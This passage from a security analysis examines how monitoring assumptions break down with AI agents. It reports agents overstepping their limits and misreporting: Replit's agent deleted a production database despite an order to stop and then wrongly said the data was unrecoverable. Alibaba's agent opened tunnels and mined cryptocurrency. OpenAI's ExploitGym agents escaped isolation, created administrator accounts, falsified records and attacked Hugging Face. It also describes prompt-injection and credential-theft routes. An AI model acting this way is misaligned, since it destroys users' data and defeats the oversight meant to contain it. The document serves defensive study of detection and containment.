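| August 12, 22:14 | Logged in with the Drift credential and listed the kinds of data stored |
| August 13, 19:33 | Looked at how Salesforce stored support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| August 14, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and checked the limits on queries |
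| August 16, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| August 17, 11:11 to 11:15 | Logged in from a new address, copied the text of the cases and deleted the export job |

Nothing in this sequence required a new privilege, because Cloudflare had already given the Drift connection access to the support cases. But the logs did show the thief connecting from rented cloud servers, using software identifiable by name, and exporting support cases in bulk, which is unusual for a website chatbot. If the connection normally came from a few known addresses, a baseline of its logins could have exposed him on the first day.

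Cloudflare learned of the theft only on August 23, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about unusual activity involving Drift. That was 11 days after the first login and six days after the export. Cloudflare recommended restricting such connections to known addresses and monitoring for large exports. It also acknowledged that records of traffic between two outside companies' systems can be hard to collect.

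The stolen text came from ordinary support conversations, where customers sometimes paste passwords and keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen cases and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, concluded that the thief mainly wanted credentials for other systems. Permission to read ordinary records could therefore have led to privileged access elsewhere.

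Drift's language model played no part in the theft, and the thief could have used any other program with the same access just as well. The case is therefore good evidence about stolen machine credentials, but it is no evidence about how agents behave.

### Agents with an operator's permissions

EchoLeak and the Drift theft show that serious harm does not always require privileged access. In two other cases, agents used privileged access they already had, so they did not need to request it.

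The first is disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a live system in December 2025. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. The tool reportedly had an operator's permissions, and nobody else had to review its changes.

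Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. It wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one cost-management service in one of 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. In a fuller statement that The Stack quotes, Amazon said an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

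The Financial Times also reported a second outage, which Amazon said never happened. In March, the newspaper reported that internal Amazon documents described a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes, among other factors, according to Fortune (2026). The documents suggest Amazon had wider concerns about such changes, but they don't show what caused the December outage.

Amazon is right that Kiro could not have deleted anything without delete permissions, and an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake. But Amazon's public statement does not describe what Kiro did. If the newspaper's account is correct, Kiro's choice of method also contributed. Which account is correct matters little for privilege monitoring, because in both the role already included the dangerous permission and nobody had to activate or approve anything new.

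The facts of the second case are clearer. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose service builds software from written requests. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted data from his production database, the one his application was using. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduces, and wrote that it "should never be possible".

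The agent then reported, also wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. An agent's account of the damage it has done is therefore a poor basis for deciding how to respond.

Lemkin's instruction to stop was only text and did not remove the agent's permission to delete. Replit responded by changing the permissions. Fortune (2025) reports that it began automatically separating development databases from production ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

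Both cases undermine the assumption that somebody asked for each privileged use. When an administrator types a command to delete a database, the command is both the request and the action, so a colleague who approves the request also approves the deletion. But an engineer who asks an agent to fix a fault has not necessarily asked it to delete anything, and Lemkin had asked for the opposite. An approval given at the start of a task covers only what the person expected the agent to do.

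### Which acts would raise an alert

Suppose the accounts-payable agent can query and edit the supplier database, and the company's SOC receives an alert whenever an account gains a privileged role or an administrator's account behaves strangely.

| Harmful act | Privilege alert? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a planted instruction and drafts payments to a criminal's account | No | Drafting payments is its job |
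| The agent splits a $14,000 invoice into two payments of $7,000 | No | Each payment is below the limit |
| A thief uses the agent's token to copy the supplier database | No | The agent's account can already read every record |
| The agent deletes supplier records to clear an error | No | It already has permission to edit the database |
| The agent approves an invoice with a colleague's password | Possibly | The SOC would have to treat approvers' accounts as privileged and notice the unfamiliar device |
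| Somebody adds the agent's account to the approvers' group | Yes | An account has gained a new role |
| The agent creates an administrator account | Yes | A new privileged account has appeared |

None of the first four acts would trigger an alert, so the premise that serious harm requires privileged access fails here. The alerts in the last two rows are still useful. An agent that processes invoices has no legitimate reason to create administrators, so false alarms should be rare. Agents do sometimes take such steps, as when OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts during the July 2026 incident.

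A SOC can cover more of the table by treating particular business actions as privileged, as well as technical roles. These could include changing a supplier's bank details, exporting a large part of the database or deleting records. Somebody in finance would have to help choose them, since analysts may not know which routine actions could cost the company a lot of money. The list also has to stay short, because if it includes every payment, privileged use will no longer be rare and the alerts will be as noisy as any others.

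### What governments recommend

Several governments published guidance on this in 2026. The fullest, issued jointly by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and their partners, advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, that advice would rule out many of the agents companies are now installing, probably including the accounts-payable agent.

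For companies that go ahead, the guidance recommends least privilege, or giving each agent only the access its task requires. It also recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. High-impact actions should require a new credential for each one, and the system should check permission at each request instead of once at startup. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

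The guidance also recommends that a person approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In one hypothetical scenario from the guidance, an organization gives an agent broad permission to write files so that it can install software updates. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs even though the insider does not. The remedies include keeping agents away from logs they could alter and holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

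In May 2026, the NCSC also recommended granting the least access for the shortest time and revoking elevated access when a task ends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Its August guidance warned against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards. For riskier uses, it recommended isolated environments that block network connections by default where possible, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organizations should be able to shut an agent down quickly in an emergency.

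Most of this is long-standing advice about administrators and service accounts, but the advice on approvals has changed more. Microsoft (2026) points out that agents carry out sequences of actions while "no single human explicitly approves each step", so an organization has to decide which steps still need a person's approval.

### What the repairs cost, and whether they work

The joint guidance gives no figures for how much its recommendations reduce harm, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Separate databases would have prevented the Replit deletion if the agent had lacked credentials for the production one. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after the December outage, which suggests it thought the control was worthwhile, but it has not published before-and-after results. The closest thing to a test is Ghifiardi's small decoy experiment, in which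 closing the leak was enough to prevent the theft.

Least privilege makes agents less useful. Reddy and Gujral discuss an option, in response to EchoLeak, to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts, but they note that Copilot might then miss relevant information. An agent that has to read suppliers' invoices can't ignore outside email. The company could instead split the work between one agent that reads invoices but can't draft payments and another that drafts payments from a fixed form. This gives an attacker fewer options, though the form could still carry a false account number from one agent to the other.

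Short-lived credentials help less when the thief works quickly. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside connections every week. The thief waited about four and a half days between his first login and the export, so a weekly replacement on a randomly chosen day would have had about a 65% chance of interrupting him. But in his final session, he logged in and copied the cases in less than four minutes. If he had exported them at his first opportunity, even a one-hour credential would probably have given him enough time. A thief who still had access to Salesloft's systems might also have been able to steal the replacement.

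Issuing a credential for each task creates a different problem, because agents can make more requests than people can review. If a company has 20 administrators who each activate a privileged role twice a week, one person can easily read the 40 requests. If it also has 200 agents that each carry out 50 privileged tasks a day, they will make 10,000 requests a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 333 hours, or the full working day of more than 40 people. Software will have to approve nearly all of them, so analysts will learn very little from an alert that an agent has activated a role. The credentials are still useful because they limit what a thief can do with each one.

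The same arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about the counts of machine identities that security vendors publish, often as a ratio to employees. The total depends on whether the vendor counts accounts, keys, certificates or temporary tokens, and it doesn't show how many of them could be used to do serious harm. The company in the example would create 10,000 credentials a day by following the governments' advice. If it gave all 200 agents the same permanent key instead, it would have far fewer credentials but be much less secure.

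*The Authority Gap*, an opinion article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, calls reliance on human approval a "dangerous fallacy" when agents process thousands of pieces of data a second. That speed is a good reason not to have people review everything an agent does, but a much weaker reason not to require approval for a few actions that are hard to reverse. For example, if a company receives two changes to supplier bank details a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the checks take 20 minutes a day.

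What the approver checks matters as much as how often she checks. If the finance employee who releases payments sees only a list the agent prepared, a payment to a criminal's account will look like all the others, because the supplier's name and the amount are correct. She would be more likely to catch it if she phoned the supplier about the change of account, using a number on file before the invoice arrived.

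A phone call would not expose the split invoice, because the company does owe the supplier $14,000. To catch the split, the payment system would have to add up what the company pays each supplier over several days and require the second signature on the total.

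## Does an account identify an actor? Attribution and records

When a change to a supplier's bank details triggers an alert, the alert identifies only an account, and somebody has to work out who or what was using it. SOCs assume this is easy. They expect each account to belong to one person or one known program, and they expect the owner to be able to settle any doubts. When somebody logged in to the supplier database with the clerk's password, the analyst knew whose account it was and whom to phone.

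People have long undermined the assumption that an account identifies one actor by sharing or stealing passwords. Security policies forbid both, so a SOC could treat them as exceptions. With agents, the company itself often arranges for several actors to use one account.

### Three records of one bank change

Suppose the bank account on file for supplier 1093 changes at 14:02. What an investigator can learn from the database's log depends on how the company connected its agent.

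The company might let the agent work through the clerk's own session:

```
14:02:11  account=clerk  source=finance-laptop-12
          action=change_bank_details  supplier=1093
```

The investigator can conclude that the change came through the clerk's session on her laptop and that she had permission to make it. He can't tell whether the clerk, her agent, or an intruder controlling the laptop made it. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that this arrangement lets an agent impersonate its user. That undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever carried out a transaction cannot credibly deny it. If the agent changed the account, the clerk may have no way to prove it. She could also blame the agent for a change she made herself.

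Alternatively, 20 copies of the agent might share one credential:

```
14:02:11  account=ap-agents  source=agent-server-3
          action=change_bank_details  supplier=1093
```

An agent probably made this change, because the request came from the server where the agents run. But the investigator can't tell which of the 20 copies it was. If each read 30 invoices that day, he has to search 600 for a planted instruction instead of 30. He also can't rule out an intruder on the server who copied the key. NIST points out that a static key works for anyone who has it, so its use doesn't prove identity.

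The company could also split the work between an agent that reads invoices and one that updates the database and drafts payments from a form, which produces an entry like this:

```
14:02:11  account=payment-agent  source=agent-server-3
          action=change_bank_details  supplier=1093
```

Each agent now has its own account, so the investigator knows that the payment agent changed the bank details. But that agent was only acting on a form, and the log entry doesn't show which agent filled it in or who started the task. An investigator who relies on this entry alone will examine an agent that did as it was asked and miss the one that read the poisoned invoice. Longer chains of agents are harder to trace, particularly if an agent starts temporary subagents for parts of a task and they no longer exist when the investigation begins.

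The missing information also affects how the company classifies the incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The three log entries would not show whether the bank change meets that definition, because none of them includes the instruction.

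### Why "was this you?" no longer settles it

An analyst who can't identify the actor from the log usually asks the account's owner. Intezer reviewed AI-related alerts and found that in many cases the user did not know about the actions recorded under her name. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a program without realizing it would read a password store. Before AI, according to Intezer, suspicious activity that the user knew nothing about usually meant an attacker had taken over the machine.

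A user's denial is weaker evidence of an intrusion when agents act without the user's knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the alerts an analyst asks about are real intrusions, and users deny the activity in 95% of those cases. If users also deny 2% of legitimate activity because they have forgotten it, a denial raises the chance of an intrusion from 1% to about 32%. If they instead deny half of legitimate activity because they didn't know their agents had done it, a denial raises the chance to only about 1.9%.

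A "yes" also becomes less reassuring, because a user who knows that her agent does odd things may assume it was responsible and vouch for something an intruder did. Asking the agent instead is unreliable. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly reported that deleted data could not be recovered. If the agent has its own account, the owner is probably the engineer who set it up, who can explain what the agent is for but may not know what it did at a particular time.

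Approval records can be similarly weak evidence that a person considered an action. NIST warns that agents that ask for permission too often teach people to click "allow" without thinking, and compares this to attackers flooding a user with login prompts until the user accepts one. The log will then record the clerk's approval of the bank change, although she never considered it.

Analysts would do better to ask whether an agent was running and what the user had told it to do. The clerk can answer that, and the analyst can then compare the task with the action under investigation. But the clerk may not have noticed that an agent was still running, and an employee who installed one against company policy may not admit it, so the SOC needs a way to check without relying on the user.

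### Finding out whether an agent was there

Canale and Soulis studied what evidence an agent leaves on a Windows computer. They divide agents into nine classes, from packaged desktop applications to home-made scripts. They divide the evidence into six layers: the program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and traces of past use. On their test computer, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, while a short home-made Python agent left only a network connection and a command shell.

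They tested their detector, which looks mainly for programs that both contact a known AI service and run commands, on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. They ran everything five times and compared the detector with three simpler rules. The table shows what each method flagged in most runs.

| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
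| Behavior: a script interpreter with a secure web connection and a command shell | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior: any program with a secure web connection and a command shell | 10 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 0 |

Three of the harmless workloads were behavioral twins, which ran an agent's script with the same commands and timing but contacted an ordinary service, such as a software package index. A rule based only on behavior cannot distinguish an agent from its twin, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. Canale and Soulis call this argument trivial, and it is sound. More training data would not help, because the detector's inputs are identical in both cases.

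Behavior may still reveal an agent, because real agents and scripts may differ in ways these simple rules ignore. Canale and Soulis suggest two such differences: the rhythm in which a model's output arrives, and the link between the end of a response and the agent's next command. The researchers built the three twins for the test, so the twins don't show how common such close resemblances are. Without them, 90% of the programs that the interpreter rule flagged would have been agents, instead of 69%. The remaining false alarm was an ordinary software installation, so the problem isn't limited to the twins.

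The detector's perfect score calls for some caution. The detector found two of the agents in only three of five runs, and Canale and Soulis had corrected its rules after seeing it fail some of the same tests. Zero false alarms in nine workloads is also compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 28%.

Timing is the bigger obstacle for an investigator. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector identifies them from Windows' temporary list of recently looked-up names. In the tests, the relevant entries lasted five minutes at most. If an agent opened a connection to such a service at 14:00 and kept it open, a scan at 15:00 would usually fail to link the agent to the service. Canale and Soulis note that continuously logging name lookups would catch agents that a periodic scan misses, but they did not test this.

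Even proof that an agent was running doesn't show that it performed a particular act. Canale and Soulis ran into this problem because an AI coding agent was running their experiment. When one of the tests started a tool server, the detector attributed the server to the coding agent. This was accurate as a description of the computer's activity, since the agent had launched the test, but it was wrong for the experiment. They had to launch later tests in a way that broke the link between the tests and the agent.

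### Mining traffic from Alibaba's training servers

Investigators at Alibaba tied specific acts to an agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces the company's ROME model, describes a burst of policy violations that Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported early one morning from servers where the team was training the model to use tools. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining.

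The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected misconfigured network controls or an outside intruder. That was a sensible guess, since the alerts pointed to servers and criminals often mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the servers' telemetry and the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed it starting the calls that led to the traffic. It had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address and had diverted processors meant for training to mining. It had not been told to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

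The more often an agent was active, the less a match in timing proves. Suppose 12 alerts all fell within the agent's active periods. The probability of this happening by chance would be one in a trillion if the agent was active 10% of the time, but about 54% if it was active 95% of the time, in which case the match would prove almost nothing. The logs of the agent's own calls are therefore stronger evidence.

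Unlike many SOCs, Alibaba's team ran both the servers and the model and had detailed records of each training episode. In a company with 200 agents that each call a tool every ten seconds, a firewall timestamp accurate to one second would match calls from about 20 of them. An agent's logs are reliable only if the agent can't alter them, and OpenAI's July 2026 incident involved falsified agent records.

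### Files that Copilot read without a record

Investigators can't match records that a product never made. When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarizes a file, the audit log should show that Copilot opened it on the user's behalf. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that this entry was sometimes missing. He could cause the gap just by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

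Korman came across the gap while testing a product that relied on the log, so employees could also have caused it by accident. Michael Bargury of Zenity, another security company, had reported the problem about a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17, but told Korman that it had no plans to disclose it. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft did not inform the affected customers or the public.

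An investigator could still trust the entries in the log, but could not conclude from the lack of an entry that nobody had read a file through Copilot. After a theft, a company may need to rule out such access to tell its customers which records are safe. Pistachio argues that any organization that used Copilot before August 18 may have an incomplete log. Korman's tests support this by showing that the gap was easy to produce, but they don't measure how many entries were missing.

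Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft's audit log is designed to record metadata about Copilot use but not the text of the prompts. Investigators have to collect the prompts through a separate tool for legal inquiries. The audit entry alone may therefore show that Copilot opened a file, but not whether it did so because of the user's request or an instruction hidden in an email.

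### Recording both the user and the agent

The simplest fix is to stop sharing accounts. NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. If each of the 20 accounts-payable agents has its own identifier, the investigator again has 30 invoices to search. But if one agent works for several clerks, its account name doesn't show which clerk it was working for at 14:02.

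A delegation token can record both. RFC 8693, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, describes how a program can exchange one OAuth token, the kind of credential that Drift used, for another. It also defines an "act" claim, short for "actor", which is a field in the token that identifies who is acting for the user. A token for the bank change might contain this:

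```
sub: clerk
act:
    sub: payment-agent
    act:
        sub: invoice-agent
```

The top line names the subject, the clerk whose authority the agents are using. The outer "act" names the payment agent, which is using the token now, and the inner "act" names the invoice agent, which acted before it. Under RFC 8693, a system that receives the token considers only the clerk and the payment agent when deciding whether to allow the request. The invoice agent's name is kept only as history, which an investigator needs to trace the earlier step.

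However, RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the clerk and the agent's requests look like hers. Prasad (2026) notes in a proposed extension that such tokens remain valid. A company can therefore follow the standard exactly and still log an entry that names only the clerk.

A shared trace identifier connects the records of different systems. When the clerk starts a task, the software creates a random number, attaches it to every request that follows, and each system writes it in its log. With a delegation token as well, the entry for the bank change would look like this:

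```
14:02:11  subject=clerk  actor=payment-agent
          earlier_actor=invoice-agent  trace=5c1e
          action=change_bank_details  supplier=1093
```

A search for 5c1e in the mailbox's log would find the email that the invoice agent had read, so nobody would have to compare timestamps as Alibaba's team did. The software that runs the agent should attach the number, because a hijacked model could leave it out or copy one from another task. Investigators still couldn't use the number to trace a task through an outside service that doesn't keep it.

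Even this entry doesn't prove that the payment agent sent the request. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, and *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares these to cash because whoever holds one can usually use it. A company can use DPoP, an existing OAuth method, to bind a token to a cryptographic key, so that a program must prove it holds the key before it can use the token. A thief who finds only the token in a configuration file then can't use it, but one who controls the agent's server may be able to use the key as well.

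If the agent follows a planted instruction, every field in the entry will still be accurate, because the clerk did delegate the task, the invoice agent did pass on the form, and the payment agent did change the account. Better identity records help an investigator find the cause quickly, but only after something else has raised suspicion.

### What NIST, the IETF and vendors had settled by late 2026

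*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's draft plan for a project on agent identity. NIST (2026) accepted comments on it until April 2, including on how to audit agents and ensure non-repudiation. According to the August blog post, which drew on those comments, existing standards can already handle many uses of agents inside companies. Consumer services are harder, because a company has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from the customers.

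In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October, and NIST plans an online resource hub and further publications. Its work on agent identity was still in progress at the end of the year.

The IETF was at an earlier stage. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Two working groups, on OAuth and on identities for software, discussed it, and a separate exploratory session covered delegation and traceability. Flanagan reports that OAuth has not always distinguished clearly between a piece of software and a particular running copy of it. Without that distinction, investigators might know that one of the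 20 accounts-payable agents changed the bank details but not which one.

Several proposals would fill the gaps in RFC 8693:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to record actors, which existing standards lack.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, would add a record of every delegation that others can verify cryptographically.
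- *OAuth 2.0 Extension* would have the user consent to a specific agent by name.

All of these are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless updated. The versions by McGuinness, by Liu and colleagues, and by Prasad had all reached their expiry dates by early November, and the IETF lists *OAuth 2.0 Extension* as expired. A lapsed draft may return in a new version, so expiry is not a rejection. But Flanagan also cautions that discussion in the OAuth group does not make a proposal a standard.

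Identity providers have mostly extended their existing products. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents and proposes no new protocol. Employees of Okta and Ping Identity, two large providers of login systems, wrote the draft with people at Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and two security companies. NIST reports that many vendors are also building agent registries and tools for delegating rights. Neither the draft nor the registries guarantee that a product's logs will name both the user and the agent, so a buyer should ask to see an actual log entry.

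Vendors also differ in what they count as one agent. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's endpoint software can now discover agents on a computer, and it counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. Two copies of Claude Code working on different tasks on the same laptop would therefore count as one agent.

Better records can reduce privacy. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview she is keeping secret from her employer. If every service in the chain receives the same identifier, someone could combine their records and learn about both the condition and the interview. A service can often check that an agent has the authority to act without learning who granted it, so a company could keep the full chain of names in its own logs and send outside services only a number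 that means nothing to them.

An account doesn't identify an actor when an agent works through a person's session or shares a key with other agents, and it becomes less reliable as identification when agents pass work to one another. Companies can fix much of this without waiting for IETF standards by giving every agent its own account and logging which user and task it is working for. Attribution is harder when a chain of agents crosses from one company to another, because each company has to record the chain in a form the other can read and verify.

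## Does a confirmed alert lead to containment? The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Good records can show an analyst what happened and who did it, but they don't stop the incident. SOCs assume that once analysts confirm an incident, someone will have the authority and technical means to contain it, and will use them.

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face is the best-documented test with AI agents of the assumption that a confirmed alert leads to containment. Both companies published long accounts, and outside researchers examined many of the agents' own records. The same agents were authorized users of OpenAI's research systems and intruders at Hugging Face, which allows an unusual comparison.

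### What OpenAI noticed, and what it did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally, and many of them logged in with one shared credential. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in earlier training runs began leaving each other notes on this server in May. Later that month, agents also used it to reach the internet.

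| Date (UTC) | What staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July 5 response still did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, which probes machines to see which services answer | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
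| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Nothing new | Resumed the evaluations |
| July 19, 12:03 | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity by Artifactory's machine identities | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Blocked ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and told Hugging Face |

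Containment came 23 days after the first alert and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in late May. OpenAI calls the July 20 measures "initial". It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family, although staff had reported the whole family shut down by July 23.

OpenAI responded much faster on July 19 than it had to the earlier alerts, and began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. All three alerts came on a weekend, though OpenAI does not say whether that affected its response.

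The technical report lists no alert between July 7 and July 19, when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of July 19 concerned OpenAI's own servers and seemed unrelated. The connection emerged on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounting OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference). Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

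OpenAI published two documents on August 26 that differ on the early warnings. The technical report says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while the public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The summary's wording fits the chronology better.

### How a true alert became an explained one

The alert on June 27 was accurate, and OpenAI's staff investigated it. They found that the evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but they advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons. An obvious possibility is that a port sweep looked normal for ExploitGym agents, which are supposed to attack software.

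To triage such an alert, an analyst has to establish whether the event happened, what caused it, and whether the cause had permission to do it. An analyst who finds a known business purpose behind the event may wrongly assume that it was also permitted. ExploitGym's agents had permission to attack the programs in their assigned tasks, but they were supposed to do so in isolation. Tracing the sweep to one of these agents should have made staff more worried, because it was evidence that the isolation was failing.

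Closing explained alerts is tempting because it is usually right. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 port-sweep alerts a year, traces 950 to authorized tests, and cannot explain the other 50. Intruders cause 10 of the unexplained alerts, and tests that have strayed outside their limits cause 19 of the explained ones.

| | Alerts | Real incidents | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced to an authorized test | 950 | 19 | 2% |
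| No known source | 50 | 10 | 20% |

An analyst who closes every explained alert will be right 98% of the time and save 95% of the work, but will miss 19 of the 29 real incidents. Each closure looks reasonable because an explained alert is only a tenth as likely to be real as an unexplained one.

This problem is older than AI agents. Any SOC that hires human penetration testers faces it, because an intruder who arrives in the same week can be mistaken for one of them. In CISA's August 2026 assessment, analysts at the government organization closed real alerts because they could not identify the affected system's owner. OpenAI staff identified the owner, but the run still continued.

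An ordinary company's agents have no instructions to hack anything, so a port sweep by the accounts-payable agent would be hard to explain, but other alerts would be easier. Suppose the agent reads thousands of supplier records on the last day of the month, and the analyst learns that it is reconciling accounts. That explains why it read the records. If it also sent a copy to an outside address, reconciling accounts wouldn't explain the copy, but an analyst who has already found a satisfying cause may not look further.

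A SOC can guard against this by having each agent's owner list, in advance, the systems the agent may contact and the kinds of action its task requires. An alert about anything outside the list stays open, even if the agent is familiar. Such a list would have helped on June 27. It would not catch the redirected payment, which uses only systems and actions the accounts-payable agent needs for its job.

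### A repaired server and the same agents

OpenAI's response on July 5 was more serious. Responders found an unauthorized user, unauthorized storage areas and added software that could run commands on the server. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its contents for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day, they removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer.

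Closing the hole and canceling the stolen credentials would have been reasonable containment against a human intruder, who would then have had to find another way in. But OpenAI itself had put the ExploitGym agents inside, and it restarted the evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet by a different route, and that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had believed the problem was fixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

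The repair did not remove the agents' reason for misbehaving. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. An agent told to solve an impossible task had a strong incentive to look for a way around the test, and the restart put thousands more agents in the same position.

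Rebuilding the server also did not change the model behind most of the attack. That model had been in training during the weeks when agents could already use the message board and reach the internet, and OpenAI's later review found that the training had rewarded some of this behavior. Clearing the message board deleted the agents' notes but did not undo what the model had learned about leaving them.

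Some of the failure was poor communication. The staff who handled the June 27 alert had recognized the message board, as had the internal team in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders of the July 5 response were aware of neither the board's existence nor its significance. If a SOC keeps explained alerts on an agent's record for a few months, whoever investigates the next alert can see that the agent's behavior has needed an explanation before.

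Stopping the run on June 27 might not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because agents already had administrator control of Artifactory by then and the ones that attacked Hugging Face started later. Not restarting until somebody had found out why supposedly isolated agents could reach each other and the network could have prevented it. Containment of an authorized agent has to cover the agent and its task as well as the route it took.

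On July 19, agents running a different internal model found a stolen signing key in a part of Artifactory that anybody in the environment could read, and used it to become administrators again. Marius Horatau, a security engineer, concludes in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that the cleanup after the first compromise had left behind the means to repeat it. But OpenAI's chronology dates the theft of the key to July 13, a week after that cleanup. OpenAI had probably not started cleaning up the second compromise because nobody there had noticed it.

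### Signals at Hugging Face that paged nobody

The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and spread through several internal clusters (groups of servers) over the weekend. The security team cut off their network access on Monday.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which a language model triages security telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise. The system detected the compromise through the correlation of several such signals. The disclosure also lists an improvement to the company's alerting: a high-severity signal now pages a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which implies that this did not reliably happen before.

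*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report by the security firm noze, gives a fuller explanation. Several layers of the defenses, including the SIEM, produced signals, but the system did not raise the severity of the alerts as it should have, and nothing combined them into one picture during the attack. *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, a personal blog post by knightmare (2026), gives a slightly different account, in which the tools had linked some of the signals but the result never reached the on-call staff. The two sources disagree about how much correlation happened in time, but in both, the telemetry existed and no alert was urgent enough to wake anyone.

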